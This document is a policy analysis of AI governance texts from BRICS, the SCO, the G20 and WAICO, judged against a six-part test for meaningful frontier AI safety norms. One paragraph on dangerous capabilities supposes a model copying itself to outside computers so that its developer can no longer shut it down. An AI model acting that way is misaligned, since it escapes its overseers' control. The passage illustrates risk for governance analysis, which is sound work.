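# Can BRICS, the G20, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and similar groupings agree meaningful safety norms for frontier AI?

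## What are these groupings, and what would count as a meaningful safety norm?

BRICS, the G20, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are groups of governments that meet to agree on common positions and, occasionally, joint projects. BRICS and the G20 grew out of concern with the world economy, and the SCO out of border talks in Central Asia. WAICO, which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026, is the only one of the four devoted to AI. Many governments outside the West would rather AI rules came from bodies like these than from the United States, the European Union or the G7, the forum of seven rich democracies. It is unclear whether these bodies can agree on anything relevant to the most capable AI systems.

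### The groupings

BRICS is an informal forum with no founding treaty or permanent staff, though its ministers and officials meet throughout the year on subjects from security to farming. Brazil, Russia, India and China began it in 2006. South Africa joined in 2011, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Iran and Ethiopia in January 2024, and Indonesia a year later. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026) counts eleven members today. Together they have about 3.8 billion people, nearly half of humanity. Jiang puts their share of world output at about a third, but the underlying figures ($29.2 trillion out of $105.4 trillion) give 28 per cent. BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) lists ten more states as partner countries, including Nigeria, Malaysia and Vietnam.

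Six states (China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) signed the *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (SCO) in 2002, and it came into force in 2003. India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus have joined since 2017. The SCO (2017) says its legal framework includes more than 25 agreements and regulations. The charter lists disarmament and arms control among its areas for cooperation, and members may add others by mutual agreement, so the SCO could adopt a text on dangerous AI within its mandate.

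The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the main Western states: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Australia, along with their ally Japan. It is therefore not an alternative to Western leadership, and in 2026 the United States holds the presidency and will host the leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The G20 is a useful comparison because it shares seven members with BRICS and, like BRICS, normally adopts only what every member accepts. If BRICS texts contain little on safety, the cause could be this practice or the absence of Western states. Comparing them with texts from the G20, which includes both the United States and China, helps to tell the two explanations apart.

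WAICO is based on a treaty but has not started work. China's foreign ministry said in November 2026 that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify the treaty, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that, under the founding agreement, a Council will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out.

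| Grouping | Members | Legal form | Secretariat | Decision rule | Powers of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS | 11 states | Informal forum | None; the year's chair organises the work | Consensus | None |
| SCO | 10 states | Treaty organisation | Beijing | Consensus, without a vote | Suspension or expulsion of a member |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Informal forum | None; the year's chair organises the work | Consensus | None |
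| WAICO | 38 founding states | Treaty organisation, not yet at work | Shanghai | The Council decides | None among its stated functions |

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. RCC is a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, and six of its member states signed the agreement.

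The SCO's power to punish is weaker than it looks in the table. Under the charter, the heads of state may suspend a member that systematically fails to meet its obligations, and may expel it if the failure continues. All the other members must agree, so any one of them can block the punishment. The charter provides for no court, fines or inspectors. Members settle disputes over its meaning through talks, and they carry out SCO decisions through their own national procedures. The secretariat in Beijing is tasked with supervising how members implement decisions, which is more than BRICS or the G20 has, but it cannot compel them to comply.

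The memberships overlap heavily. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* lists Brazil, Russia, China, Indonesia and South Africa among WAICO's first signatories. Iran signed two weeks later, together with Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). At least six of the eleven BRICS members and nine of the ten SCO members have signed. A government that rejects wording in one of these bodies can therefore usually reject it in the next as well.

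### The case for small groups, and the case against

Cooperation is *minilateral* when a limited set of states, chosen for a purpose, works together. Multilateral cooperation is open to all states, and bilateral cooperation involves two. The usual argument for small groups is partly that they have fewer relationships to manage. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, each with its own disputes and possible trades, while the eleven members of BRICS form 55. In a smaller group, it is easier to learn what each party wants, to trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another, and to notice who has broken a promise. A small group can also reserve certain benefits for its members, such as finance or access to computing power, which gives them a reason to stay.

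The number of members matters even more under a consensus rule, which allows a text to be adopted only if no member objects. Suppose, crudely, that each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a given sentence. The SCO's six founders would then all accept it 74 per cent of the time, its present ten members 60 per cent, and the G20's 21 members 34 per cent. All 193 UN members would accept it about once in 20,000 attempts. Governments do not actually decide independently, and drafters change a sentence until the objections stop, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect. The SCO's history fits this pattern. Its membership stayed at six for sixteen years and then grew to ten in seven, and a profile by IPD, a Pakistani site, says this enlargement is why the consensus rule "now binds much harder than it did".

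A small group has a weakness if the state whose conduct matters most is outside it. The United States belongs to neither BRICS nor the SCO, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) places all 29 of WAICO's first signatories in the Global South, a term it extends to include Russia. A norm from any of these three groups could affect American companies only indirectly.

Even a body with far wider ambitions can also lack a major state. A forum post that compares voting rules, *lit review of some international organisations*, gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which states set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining before such mining was possible. The United States stayed out when it could not get weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more than others'. ITER, the fusion energy project that includes the United States, China, Russia, India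 and the EU, does weight its votes, with 45 per cent for the EU and about 10 per cent for any other member, though many of its decisions still need unanimity. According to the post, the United States also gave up some control over Intelsat, a satellite system it could have built alone, because it wanted the good publicity of an international organisation. Powerful states will sometimes accept limits if the terms suit them, but BRICS, the SCO and the G20 cannot offer them weighted voting.

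The other common objection is that a grouping's rules lack legitimacy with states that had no part in writing them. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His remark applies to WAICO as well, since its 38 founders make up a fifth of the UN's membership.

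Any sovereign state may join WAICO, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, and a Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly. WAICO is thus a minilateral body that aims to become multilateral. Each new member would strengthen its claim to speak for the world, but would also make precise wording harder to agree on if the Council works by consensus.

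### How a summit text comes about

A leaders' declaration takes months to write. The state in the chair picks the year's themes and circulates a first draft. The chair rotates among the members. In the SCO it generally follows the order of the Russian alphabet, and Pakistan holds it for 2026–27. Officials then negotiate the draft line by line. In BRICS and the G20, each leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, for this work. The SCO has a council of national coordinators, which must meet at least three times a year, and its foreign ministers typically meet a month before the leaders do. Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets, often with rival versions side by side, and pass whatever they cannot settle up to ministers. Only a few disputes reach the leaders, and the declaration is adopted if no member objects.

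In an interview published by the SCO (2017), its Secretary-General at the time, Rashid Alimov, acknowledged that some experts see the consensus rule as a minority veto and an obstacle to quick action. He replied that a veto ends a discussion, whereas consensus obliges members to keep looking for a solution that suits everyone. For a text on AI safety the difference may be small, because that search can go on for years. China's own proposals for economic cooperation in the SCO have met "endless foot-dragging", according to China Policy's *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation power structure and decision-making*, even though China is the organisation's largest economy and hosts its secretariat.

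When a member objects to a sentence in a declaration, the drafters usually weaken the sentence until the member accepts it, rather than abandon the whole declaration. The *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* has several examples. On the war in Ukraine, which one BRICS member is fighting, the leaders only "recall our national positions". They condemn the June 2025 military strikes on Iran without identifying who carried them out. On AI, they call for a collective global effort to establish governance but add "in accordance with sovereign laws", which lets a government sign without changing anything at home.

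The SCO charter also allows two ways to avoid a deadlock. A member may record a dissenting opinion without blocking a decision, and members with no interest in a project may stay out while the others go ahead. Under the second provision, a few SCO states could in principle start testing AI models together and let the rest join later.

### Frontier AI and dangerous capabilities

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Almost all the companies that build frontier models are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or Chinese, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. China is the only member of BRICS or the SCO with a company at that level.

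A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a model that could enable severe harm. The most cited example is help with biological weapons. A model might guide someone with no laboratory training through growing and spreading a pathogen, and correct mistakes that would otherwise stop the attempt. In cyberattacks, a model might find an unknown flaw in the software that runs power stations and attack hundreds of them in one night. Loss of control could happen even without a malicious user. A model working on a long task might copy itself to outside computers, so that its developer could no longer shut it down.

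Much of what governments write about AI deals with other issues, such as privacy, discrimination, jobs and poor countries' access to the technology. These issues matter, but a company could satisfy every provision on them and still release a model with all the abilities just described.

Safety duties for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, also need to begin before release. After that, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

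### A test in six parts

To count as a meaningful safety norm, a text must be precise enough that it could change what a developer does. A workable standard is whether it does six things: names a hazard, gives a threshold clear enough that two honest readers would agree on which models it covers, states a duty, says who bears that duty, provides verification by someone other than the party that made the promise, and attaches a consequence to failure.

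This invented sentence meets every criterion: "Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a developer shall have an independent laboratory test whether the model helps untrained people to make biological weapons; the laboratory shall report the result to the secretariat, and members shall close their markets to any developer that omits the test." This one, also invented, is in the usual style of summit statements: "We encourage all stakeholders to promote safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI and to address its potential risks, in line with national circumstances."

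| Question | Strong sentence | Weak sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard | Yes: biological weapons | No: "potential risks" could be anything |
| 2. Threshold | Yes: 10²⁶ operations in training | No |
| 3. Duty | Yes: a test before release | No: "encourage" requires nothing |
| 4. Bearer | Yes: the developer | No: "all stakeholders" singles out nobody |
| 5. Verification | Yes: an outside laboratory that reports to the secretariat | No |
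| 6. Consequence | Yes: loss of markets | No |

Most real sentences do some of the things on the list but not all. "Each member shall name a contact point for serious AI incidents" states a duty and specifies who bears it. It does nothing else on the list, but it would still be useful during an incident.

The test measures precision, and a precise rule can still be a bad one. Under the strong sentence above, a developer whose model failed the biological test could report the failure and release the model anyway. As training methods improve, a later model might also acquire the same dangerous ability with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and so fall below the rule's threshold. A full score shows only that a text is specific enough to check and to argue about.

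Legal force is not among the six questions, because whether a text is binding doesn't determine how precise it is. For example, WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises one of the treaty's aims as ensuring that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Those words alone don't give any company or ministry a specific task.

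A norm can matter without passing all six parts. It can establish shared definitions, or create an expectation that lawmakers later turn into a rule that a regulator enforces. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system in terms that closely follow an earlier non-binding text from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Political statements can also lead to institutions. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative on AI governance that Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, less than three years before the treaty. This slower path may be more realistic for the groupings, since even the SCO depends on its members' national laws to carry out its decisions. Even without verification or penalties, a summit sentence that names a hazard and a duty is more useful to legislators than one that welcomes trustworthy AI.

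## What have BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation agreed on AI?

BRICS leaders have adopted one document entirely about AI, a statement from their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. Otherwise, they have agreed on short passages about AI in longer declarations and supported several small bodies for research, training and technical standards. SCO leaders have also covered AI in general declarations, and their ministers have agreed on a roadmap for joint work. Governments in both groupings mainly want wider access to AI and the freedom to regulate it in their own way.

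### From a study group to a leaders' statement

BRICS took up AI governance in 2023, shortly after the G7 did. According to Jiang, the United States and Europe led the first efforts to write international rules after generative AI spread early that year, and the G7 opened its Hiroshima AI Process in May. In August, at the BRICS summit in Johannesburg, Xi Jinping announced that the members had agreed to set up an AI study group. It would belong to the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a joint research body for telecommunications.

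According to Jiang, the group covers key technologies, algorithms, standards and applications. Its mandate comes from two declarations by communications ministers, who usually deal with networks and the digital industry. Its work on standards could in principle include tests for dangerous capabilities, but nothing in Jiang's description suggests that it does.

Jiang reports that a year later, in the Kazan Declaration of October 2024, the leaders said rapid advances in AI offered new opportunities for economic and social development. They supported a key role for the United Nations and encouraged further talks on AI, including through the Institute of Future Networks. Jiang also reports that Russia used the summit to propose a "Global South Data Governance Framework", which would give developing countries an equal voice in writing the rules for moving data across borders. The longer text that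 followed took up both the UN's role and the control of data.

BRICS leaders approved a separate document on AI at their 2025 summit in Rio, which Brazil chaired. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) describes it as the first consensus text on global AI governance that BRICS leaders had issued. The leaders gave it the same prominence in the summit's main declaration as their framework on climate finance.

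### What the leaders asked for at Rio

BRICS's *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has 21 headed paragraphs on topics from market competition to schools. The leaders call the contents "guidelines" and leave their application to national law, existing international agreements and technical standards. A member can therefore support every paragraph and still decide for itself what it requires at home.

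Some of the requests are for the members, but many are for outsiders, particularly the states and companies that control advanced chips, finance and technical standards.

| Theme | What members should do | What others should do |
|---|---|---|
| The UN at the centre | Coordinate their positions and help new UN bodies on AI start work | Avoid duplicate initiatives; give developing countries a real part in decisions |
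| Digital sovereignty | Support each country's right to make its own rules | Respect that right |
| Access to technology | Cooperate to spread AI technology, skills and risk management | Make components and finance easier to obtain |
| Open source | Encourage open development, in line with national policy | Avoid barriers to AI development and supply chains |
| Data governance | Build data rules on an earlier BRICS understanding | Give developing countries fair and secure access to good data |
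| Intellectual property | Protect copyright against unauthorised use by AI | Developers should pay fairly and be open about what goes into and comes out of models |
| Technical standards | Involve governments, standards bodies and UN agencies | Stop using standards to keep small companies and poorer countries out of markets |

**The United Nations.** The leaders want the UN to be the main place for AI governance because every state has a seat there. They argue that competing initiatives could worsen existing inequalities and weaken the legitimacy of global rules. They write that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs". This is some of the firmest language in the document, and it is about how institutions are organised rather than any harm from AI.

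They also promise to help bring two UN projects into operation: an international scientific panel that brings together evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. This promise is easier to check than most of the others because members' votes and speeches at the UN are public.

A year after Rio, at least six BRICS members had signed the treaty creating WAICO, which is not part of the UN. Whether this contradicts the Rio statement depends on what counts as duplication. The leaders had recognised "complementary roles" for regional and other frameworks, so WAICO's supporters can say it adds to the UN's work. But the statement gives no criteria for distinguishing complementary organisations from duplicates, so any member can object to initiatives it dislikes as duplicates and exempt its own.

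In the Rio statement, BRICS leaders use **digital sovereignty** to mean each country's right to regulate AI within its borders, build up its own technology, protect its data and shield its citizens from AI risks. The leaders set no minimum level of protection, so a member could cite the same paragraph to justify either banning a dangerous model or doing nothing.

In another paragraph, the leaders stress the importance of avoiding "regulatory fragmentation", which is likely to some degree if eleven governments each write their own rules. They propose interoperable standards, which are technical specifications that let systems work together even where laws differ. Such standards can solve problems like incompatible file formats. They are less helpful when one country wants a model tested before release and another does not, because the two disagree about whether testing should be required at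 all.

**Access to technology.** The leaders say all countries have the right to develop, use and benefit from AI, whatever their level of development. They ask for cooperation to make AI technology and "critical components" easier to obtain. The most important components are advanced chips. American companies design most of these chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. The leaders don't name any country, but only a few governments could grant their request.

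BRICS therefore has trouble using access as a *club good*, a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. Members can share models, training and some computing power, but many depend on outsiders for the best hardware. Jiang reports that India's government, for example, put about $1.25 billion into its national AI programme, partly to buy chips from the American company Nvidia. A BRICS promise of access would be worth more to India if the group could supply the chips itself.

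The same paragraph includes help for poorer countries to develop "risk management frameworks", so a BRICS training programme could cover model testing without a new mandate from the leaders.

The leaders encourage developers to release AI systems as open source so that others can study and improve them. One reason is that small or specialised open models can run cheaply on modest equipment. Another is that outside researchers can audit a system they can download. The policy also suits China commercially. In China Daily, Jiang lists open-source models among the strengths China brings to BRICS.

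A developer cannot recall an open model, so an audit that finds a dangerous ability after release comes too late. The leaders could have encouraged publication and still asked for tests beforehand, but they set only the general condition that open development should be "in line with national policies and priorities".

**Data governance.** AI developers need large amounts of data, and the leaders want developing countries to have fair and secure access to it. But some of their countries' laws limit data sharing. By Jiang's account, Russia requires companies to collect, store and initially process Russians' personal data inside the country, and a state regulator must approve transfers abroad. Iran keeps government data and important industrial data on a national network. A strong duty to share would have required both governments to loosen their controls. The leaders avoided this by also calling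 for respect for applicable law and national security.

**Intellectual property.** In this part of the statement, the leaders call for protection against unauthorised use of copyrighted work and fair payment for its owners, which would directly cost developers money. They also want safeguards that include transparency about models' inputs and outputs. This is more specific than a call for trustworthy AI, and a legislature could turn it into a duty to publish a summary of the training data. That would mostly help authors and artists. It would do less for safety, because a company could disclose every book it had used and still know little about what its model could do in a laboratory.

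Elsewhere the leaders ask for lower energy and water use, protection for workers, and models trained on more languages and cultures. To reduce discrimination, they call for "independent audit mechanisms". These are close to verification as described in the earlier test, but the audits would examine bias. Shorter passages deal with malicious use, human oversight and artificial general intelligence.

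The guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". This restriction probably made agreement easier, since members could discuss AI in schools and hospitals without discussing their weapons programmes. It is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because an army can use the same model that a company sells to offices. The leaders did not explain whether the safeguards in a civilian model should remain when a defence ministry buys it.

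### What the leaders promised to do themselves

In eight sentences, the leaders say what they or their countries "will" do, such as work with companies and researchers, support local research, and coordinate their approach to AI in international forums. None of the eight includes a date, a budget or a responsible ministry. Only the UN work and the diplomatic coordination come close to being commitments in the strict sense of promises of identifiable future action.

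Foreign ministers have nevertheless promised to carry out the statement. BRICS's *Joint Media Statement* (2025), issued that September, lists it among the Rio decisions they would implement, and they repeated the promise the following May. The AI statement sets so few definite tasks that a government could describe almost any national AI programme as implementation. The promise is therefore easy to keep, and keeping it would be little evidence that members had changed course.

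The leaders invited suggestions, particularly from other developing countries, and said they would remain open to revising the guidelines. A member that wanted a paragraph on testing frontier models could therefore propose it as a revision. The consensus rule would still apply, but the member would not need to persuade the others to create a new process.

### The foreign ministers' text of May 2026

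The BRICS foreign ministers' meeting in May 2026, chaired by India, ended in a chair's statement rather than a joint one because members could not agree on the war involving Iran. AI does not appear to have caused the disagreement. The *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) records "differing views among some members" on the Middle East, but its AI paragraph contains no reservation. A chair's statement is weaker evidence of agreement than a joint statement because the chair takes responsibility for the wording.

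The ministers began with AI's "immense opportunity" for growth and sustainable development. They listed areas for international cooperation: access to AI resources, safety and security, energy efficiency, science, trustworthy technology, economic growth, social good and risk reduction. The list closely follows the working themes of the AI Impact Summit, which India had hosted in February. The ministers congratulated India on the summit and acknowledged the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai.

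The May paragraph is very short compared with the Rio statement, and it lists safety without defining it. But it usefully links safety to access, as the ministers want wider access to AI "while ensuring its safety". Some supporters of the BRICS approach put access first. Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology told China Daily that discussion abroad had dwelt on security risks and neglected the development gap. In his view, the Rio statement makes governments consider how every country can use AI before they discuss regulating it.

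In a separate paragraph on employment, the ministers recognised that AI creates jobs but also displaces workers and can increase inequality. They encouraged labour ministries to cooperate, but did not assign any task to AI companies.

### What changed at New Delhi

BRICS leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 12 September 2026. It has 140 paragraphs, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese text (2026), the leaders credit India with holding more than 400 meetings in 30 cities during its year as chair.

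On AI, the leaders repeated much of what the ministers had written in May. Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports that they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" to stimulate growth and sustainable development for all, in almost the same words as the ministers' opening sentence. People's Daily's abridged Chinese version of the declaration (2026) has two further sentences on AI. In one, the leaders call the use of AI for growth and social good essential to a fair and prosperous future, especially for the Global South. In the other, they praise the Shanghai conference for contributing to international cooperation.

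They also took some practical steps:

- They encouraged every member to nominate a national branch of the Institute of Future Networks.
- They welcomed the start of work at the BRICS Center for Industrial Competences, which the members run with the UN's industrial development agency. In May, ministers had still been encouraging members to join it. The centre now provides a place to exchange experience on AI in industry.
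- They noted a Chinese proposal for a network of cooperation on digital technology, with an information portal. In diplomatic texts, to "note" a proposal is to acknowledge it without approving it.

It is harder to establish what the leaders dropped, because the People's Daily version is abridged. It contains none of the ministers' words on AI safety, no promise to implement the Rio statement and no mention of India's AI Impact Summit, although India chaired the drafting and had reason to include the summit. The newspaper's editors cut three paragraphs praising India's hosting and chairmanship, all of which appear in Xinhua's longer version, and they may have cut the sentences on safety too. The abridged text is still good evidence that the leaders repeated the message about growth, but its omissions are weak evidence that they retreated on safety.

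Other BRICS meetings in 2026 had similar priorities. The BRICS Science Academies Forum's joint statement on AI for sustainable development (2026) warned that a few countries and firms hold most AI capability, which deepens the digital divide. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reports that members of parliament from BRICS countries met in New Delhi in October and supported "equitable access to AI for the Global South". Scientists and legislators do not have to agree on every line of a leaders' declaration, so they could have given more attention to extreme risks. Their focus on access suggests that the concern is widely shared and not just wording that eleven governments could accept.

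China takes over the chair in 2027 and will host the next summit, so it will write the first draft of the leaders' text. As the only member with companies at the frontier, it could offer precise wording about its own developers. It could equally use the year to promote WAICO and the Chinese projects already in the declaration.

### The SCO's texts

SCO leaders met in Tianjin on 31 August and 1 September 2025, with China in the chair. In the Tianjin Declaration, they affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. They also pledged to work together against its risks and to make the technology safer, more accountable and more transparent. BRICS leaders had agreed on a very similar right to AI in Rio eight weeks earlier, which is unsurprising because China, Russia, India and Iran belong to both groupings.

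The SCO leaders supported a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia, which Tajikistan had proposed and the Assembly adopted in July 2025. Tajikistan also plans a regional AI centre in its capital, Dushanbe. Such a centre could give small states without a frontier developer training and computing power that they would struggle to pay for alone.

The SCO's digital ministers had already approved a roadmap for its AI cooperation programme at a meeting in Chengdu in June 2025. A roadmap can be more useful than a declaration if it assigns tasks to named officials, because the SCO's secretariat then has specific work to supervise.

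In Tianjin, the SCO's leaders addressed AI risk by describing qualities that AI should have, such as reliability and transparency. They set no level of capability at which a developer would have to act. The Tianjin wording is no longer the SCO's most recent position, because the leaders adopted the Bishkek Declaration in September 2026.

### Bodies, money and output

Both groupings have issued declarations on AI and set up bodies, but most of these bodies promote the use of AI and did not start with a safety mandate.

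| Body or programme | Who leads it | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group of the Institute of Future Networks | BRICS members | Joint research on algorithms, standards and applications | Set up; members still invited to name national branches in 2026 |
| China–BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center | China | Policy talks, business contacts and training | 55 events for companies; 105 officials trained |
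| Innovation centre in Xiamen | China, with BRICS members | Industrial and digital skills | Courses, a scholarship and a forum in 2026 |
| BRICS Center for Industrial Competences | BRICS members and the UN | Exchange on new technology in industry | At work by September 2026 |
| BRICS agreement on standards | BRICS members | Joint work on technical standards | Signed in July 2026 |
| BRICS digital cooperation network | China | Contacts and an information portal | Proposed |
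| SCO roadmap on AI | SCO ministers | Carry out the cooperation programme | Approved in June 2025 |
| China–SCO AI application centre | China | Joint applications of AI | Plan presented in May 2025 |
| Regional AI centre in Dushanbe | Tajikistan | Skills and applications in Central Asia | Planned |

The China–BRICS centre has the clearest record of activity. Jiang dates its launch to July 2024 and its inauguration in Shanghai to January 2025, when it also opened a platform for matching companies, transferring technology and training staff. But China Daily says that Xi announced its establishment at the Kazan summit in October 2024. If Jiang's dates are right, China launched it before the summit, so the centre did not result from the Kazan text.

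Xu Shan, an expert at the centre, told the state newspaper China Daily that the centre had held 55 events to match AI suppliers with customers and had trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries, fewer than two per country. BRICS has eleven members and ten partner countries, so at least 37 of the 58 countries were neither. The training therefore spreads Chinese contacts and expertise widely and is not reserved for BRICS members. Xu's figures do not show how many contracts followed the events or whether any of the trained officials later changed a rule in their own country.

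The centre could still be useful for safety. It already brings senior officials together and runs courses, so it could add one on how to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or how to report a serious incident. Because China runs the centre, a new course might not need the consent of all eleven BRICS governments. But China also largely controls the curriculum and the choice of trainees, which could make the centre less acceptable to India.

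BRICS members signed their agreement on standards in Bengaluru in July 2026, and China Daily calls it their first collective attempt to shape international AI standards. A technical standard specifies how to build, describe or test a product. Governments can refer to it in law and buyers can require it in contracts, so companies may have to follow a standard that is formally voluntary. The agreement lets members coordinate within the organisations that write standards. Its value for safety will depend on what they choose to standardise. A common test for dangerous biological knowledge would help a regulator decide whether to allow a model's release, whereas a common format for describing training data would help companies trade.

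Other BRICS projects concern the infrastructure that AI depends on. In May 2026, the foreign ministers welcomed a task force on submarine cables and progress in discussing a feasibility study for a high-speed network between their countries. At New Delhi, the leaders supported further voluntary cooperation on cables. They also praised a working group on smart manufacturing and robotics, which shares technical solutions, develops standards and trains staff.

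There is less evidence of funding from the groupings themselves. The Rio statement contains no AI fund, and the ministers' passages on AI and industrial bodies in May give no budgets or staff numbers. BRICS has a lender, the New Development Bank. The leaders at Rio mentioned development banks as one way to reduce gaps in infrastructure, and the ministers in May encouraged the bank to finance innovation and infrastructure. They set no target for lending to AI.

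National governments have spent far more visibly. Jiang reports that Brazil, besides India with its $1.25 billion, set aside about $4 billion for its 2024–28 AI plan, which includes data centres and domestic production of memory chips. Whatever BRICS agrees, each of these governments can attach conditions to the equipment and services it buys, such as requiring that a model be tested before a ministry uses it.

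China promised larger sums to SCO members at Tianjin: 2 billion yuan in grants during 2025, and 10 billion yuan in loans over three years to the banks in the SCO's Interbank Consortium. The leaders also decided to establish an SCO development bank. These are general development funds, so they could pay for data centres or a laboratory that tests models, but the members would first have to choose AI over roads, railways and power stations.

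## What has the G20 achieved on AI with the United States in the room?

The G20 agreed on AI principles in June 2019, four years before BRICS announced its AI study group. The United States, China and Russia all accepted them. Later G20 texts gave more weight to development and access to technology. In 2026, when the United States chaired the G20, ministers shifted their focus to faster adoption and lighter regulation.

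### The principles of 2019

G20 leaders first took up AI in 2018 at Buenos Aires, according to the G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that tracks the summits. Japan chaired the G20 in 2019. Trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June that year and adopted five AI principles that the OECD had finished the month before.

The OECD's text took three years to produce. Japan proposed AI guidelines to the G7 in 2016 and then encouraged the OECD to study AI. In 2018 the OECD brought together experts from about 20 governments, along with companies, trade unions and civil society. Its 36 members and six other states adopted the text in May 2019. The G20's principles are "identical" to the OECD's, according to Yoichi Iida, who led the G20 talks for Japan. He was correcting an OECD official who had called them "similar" at a session in November 2019, transcribed in the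 Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

The five principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. They apply to "AI actors", which include companies that deploy and operate a system as well as those that build it. The safety principle in the annex that the G20 (2019) adopted is fairly demanding. Systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". AI actors should manage risk at every phase of a system's life and keep track of data, processes and decisions so that others can investigate what the system did.

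A developer that released a model without considering how criminals might use it would fall short of this principle. But the ministers did not say what makes a risk unreasonable or who decides. They also tied the duties to each actor's role, the context and the "state of art", so a company can largely judge its own performance.

### Why China and Russia could accept them

China and Russia had not signed the OECD's principles when the G20 met, as The Japan Times (2019) noted. They probably found it easier to agree to the G20 text because it is not legally binding. In their G20 statement (2019), the ministers described the principles as "non-binding", and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of international AI documents, likewise finds that the text places no direct legal obligation on states or organisations.

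The G20 "supports" the five principles in the annex but only "takes note of" its recommendations to governments. Those recommendations ask governments to work together in the OECD, which includes neither China nor Russia, and to gather evidence on how well they are carrying out the principles. China and Russia could therefore endorse good conduct by AI actors without accepting the OECD as a place to compare their own policies. Iida was right that the principles are identical to the OECD's, but the G20 gave the recommendations less support than the OECD had.

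Much of the content was also familiar. A Chinese participant in the November session listed ideas from her government's own 2019 principles, including "responsible", "trustworthy" and "human-centric". She added that China stressed the development of AI, which fits with the first principle, on inclusive growth.

The commitment to "human rights and democratic values" is harder to explain. The United States and China had agreed on the wording but not on what it required. At the same session, Robert Strayer, an American State Department official, presented the OECD principles as the shared values of democracies, five months after China had accepted the same words. He contrasted the principles with China's use of facial recognition to pick out people whom it then sent to camps.

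### The turn to development and access

At Rome in 2021, leaders promised to keep putting the principles into practice while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups. The G20 Research Group put compliance with that promise at 73 per cent. Four developing countries, Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa, then held the chair in consecutive years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies a push for wider inclusion and representation across all four summits. Brasil de Fato's *G20 concludes 2025 summit with unified commitments on climate action* (2025) reports that South Africa's presidency described its work as "building on the developmental agenda" of the previous three.

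The New Delhi summit in September 2023 was the G20's first since ChatGPT had made generative AI a subject for heads of government. Some leaders wanted global oversight. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, suggested an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence for governments but has no regulatory powers, according to TechCentral (2023). The leaders agreed on more modest wording, promising "responsible AI development, deployment and use" and a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach", as PYMNTS's *Can world leaders use artificial intelligence for good* reports.

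India also secured a permanent seat for the African Union, which by Carnegie's figures raised the G20's share of the world's population from 65 to 80 per cent. The seat gave African states a direct say in AI texts and added one more member whose agreement the drafters need.

Leaders made further commitments on AI at Rio de Janeiro in 2024, where they also started a review of the G20's first twenty years. Sidiropoulos (2025), in *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, reports that the review found that members often failed to carry out commitments when there was no immediate crisis, and that the G20's growing agenda had made it less focused. By 2025 the G20 had 22 working groups and three task forces.

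South Africa devoted one of those task forces to AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. Its discussions covered fair access to data, ethical uses of AI and support for African research, according to Farmer's Weekly's *G20 Task Force Three*. The plans included a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help countries write AI strategies and laws. The facility could help a government without specialist staff set rules for the models it buys. Mondli Gungubele, South Africa's deputy communications minister, told the task force that the voice of the Global South should be "embedded in every line" of the declaration it was preparing.

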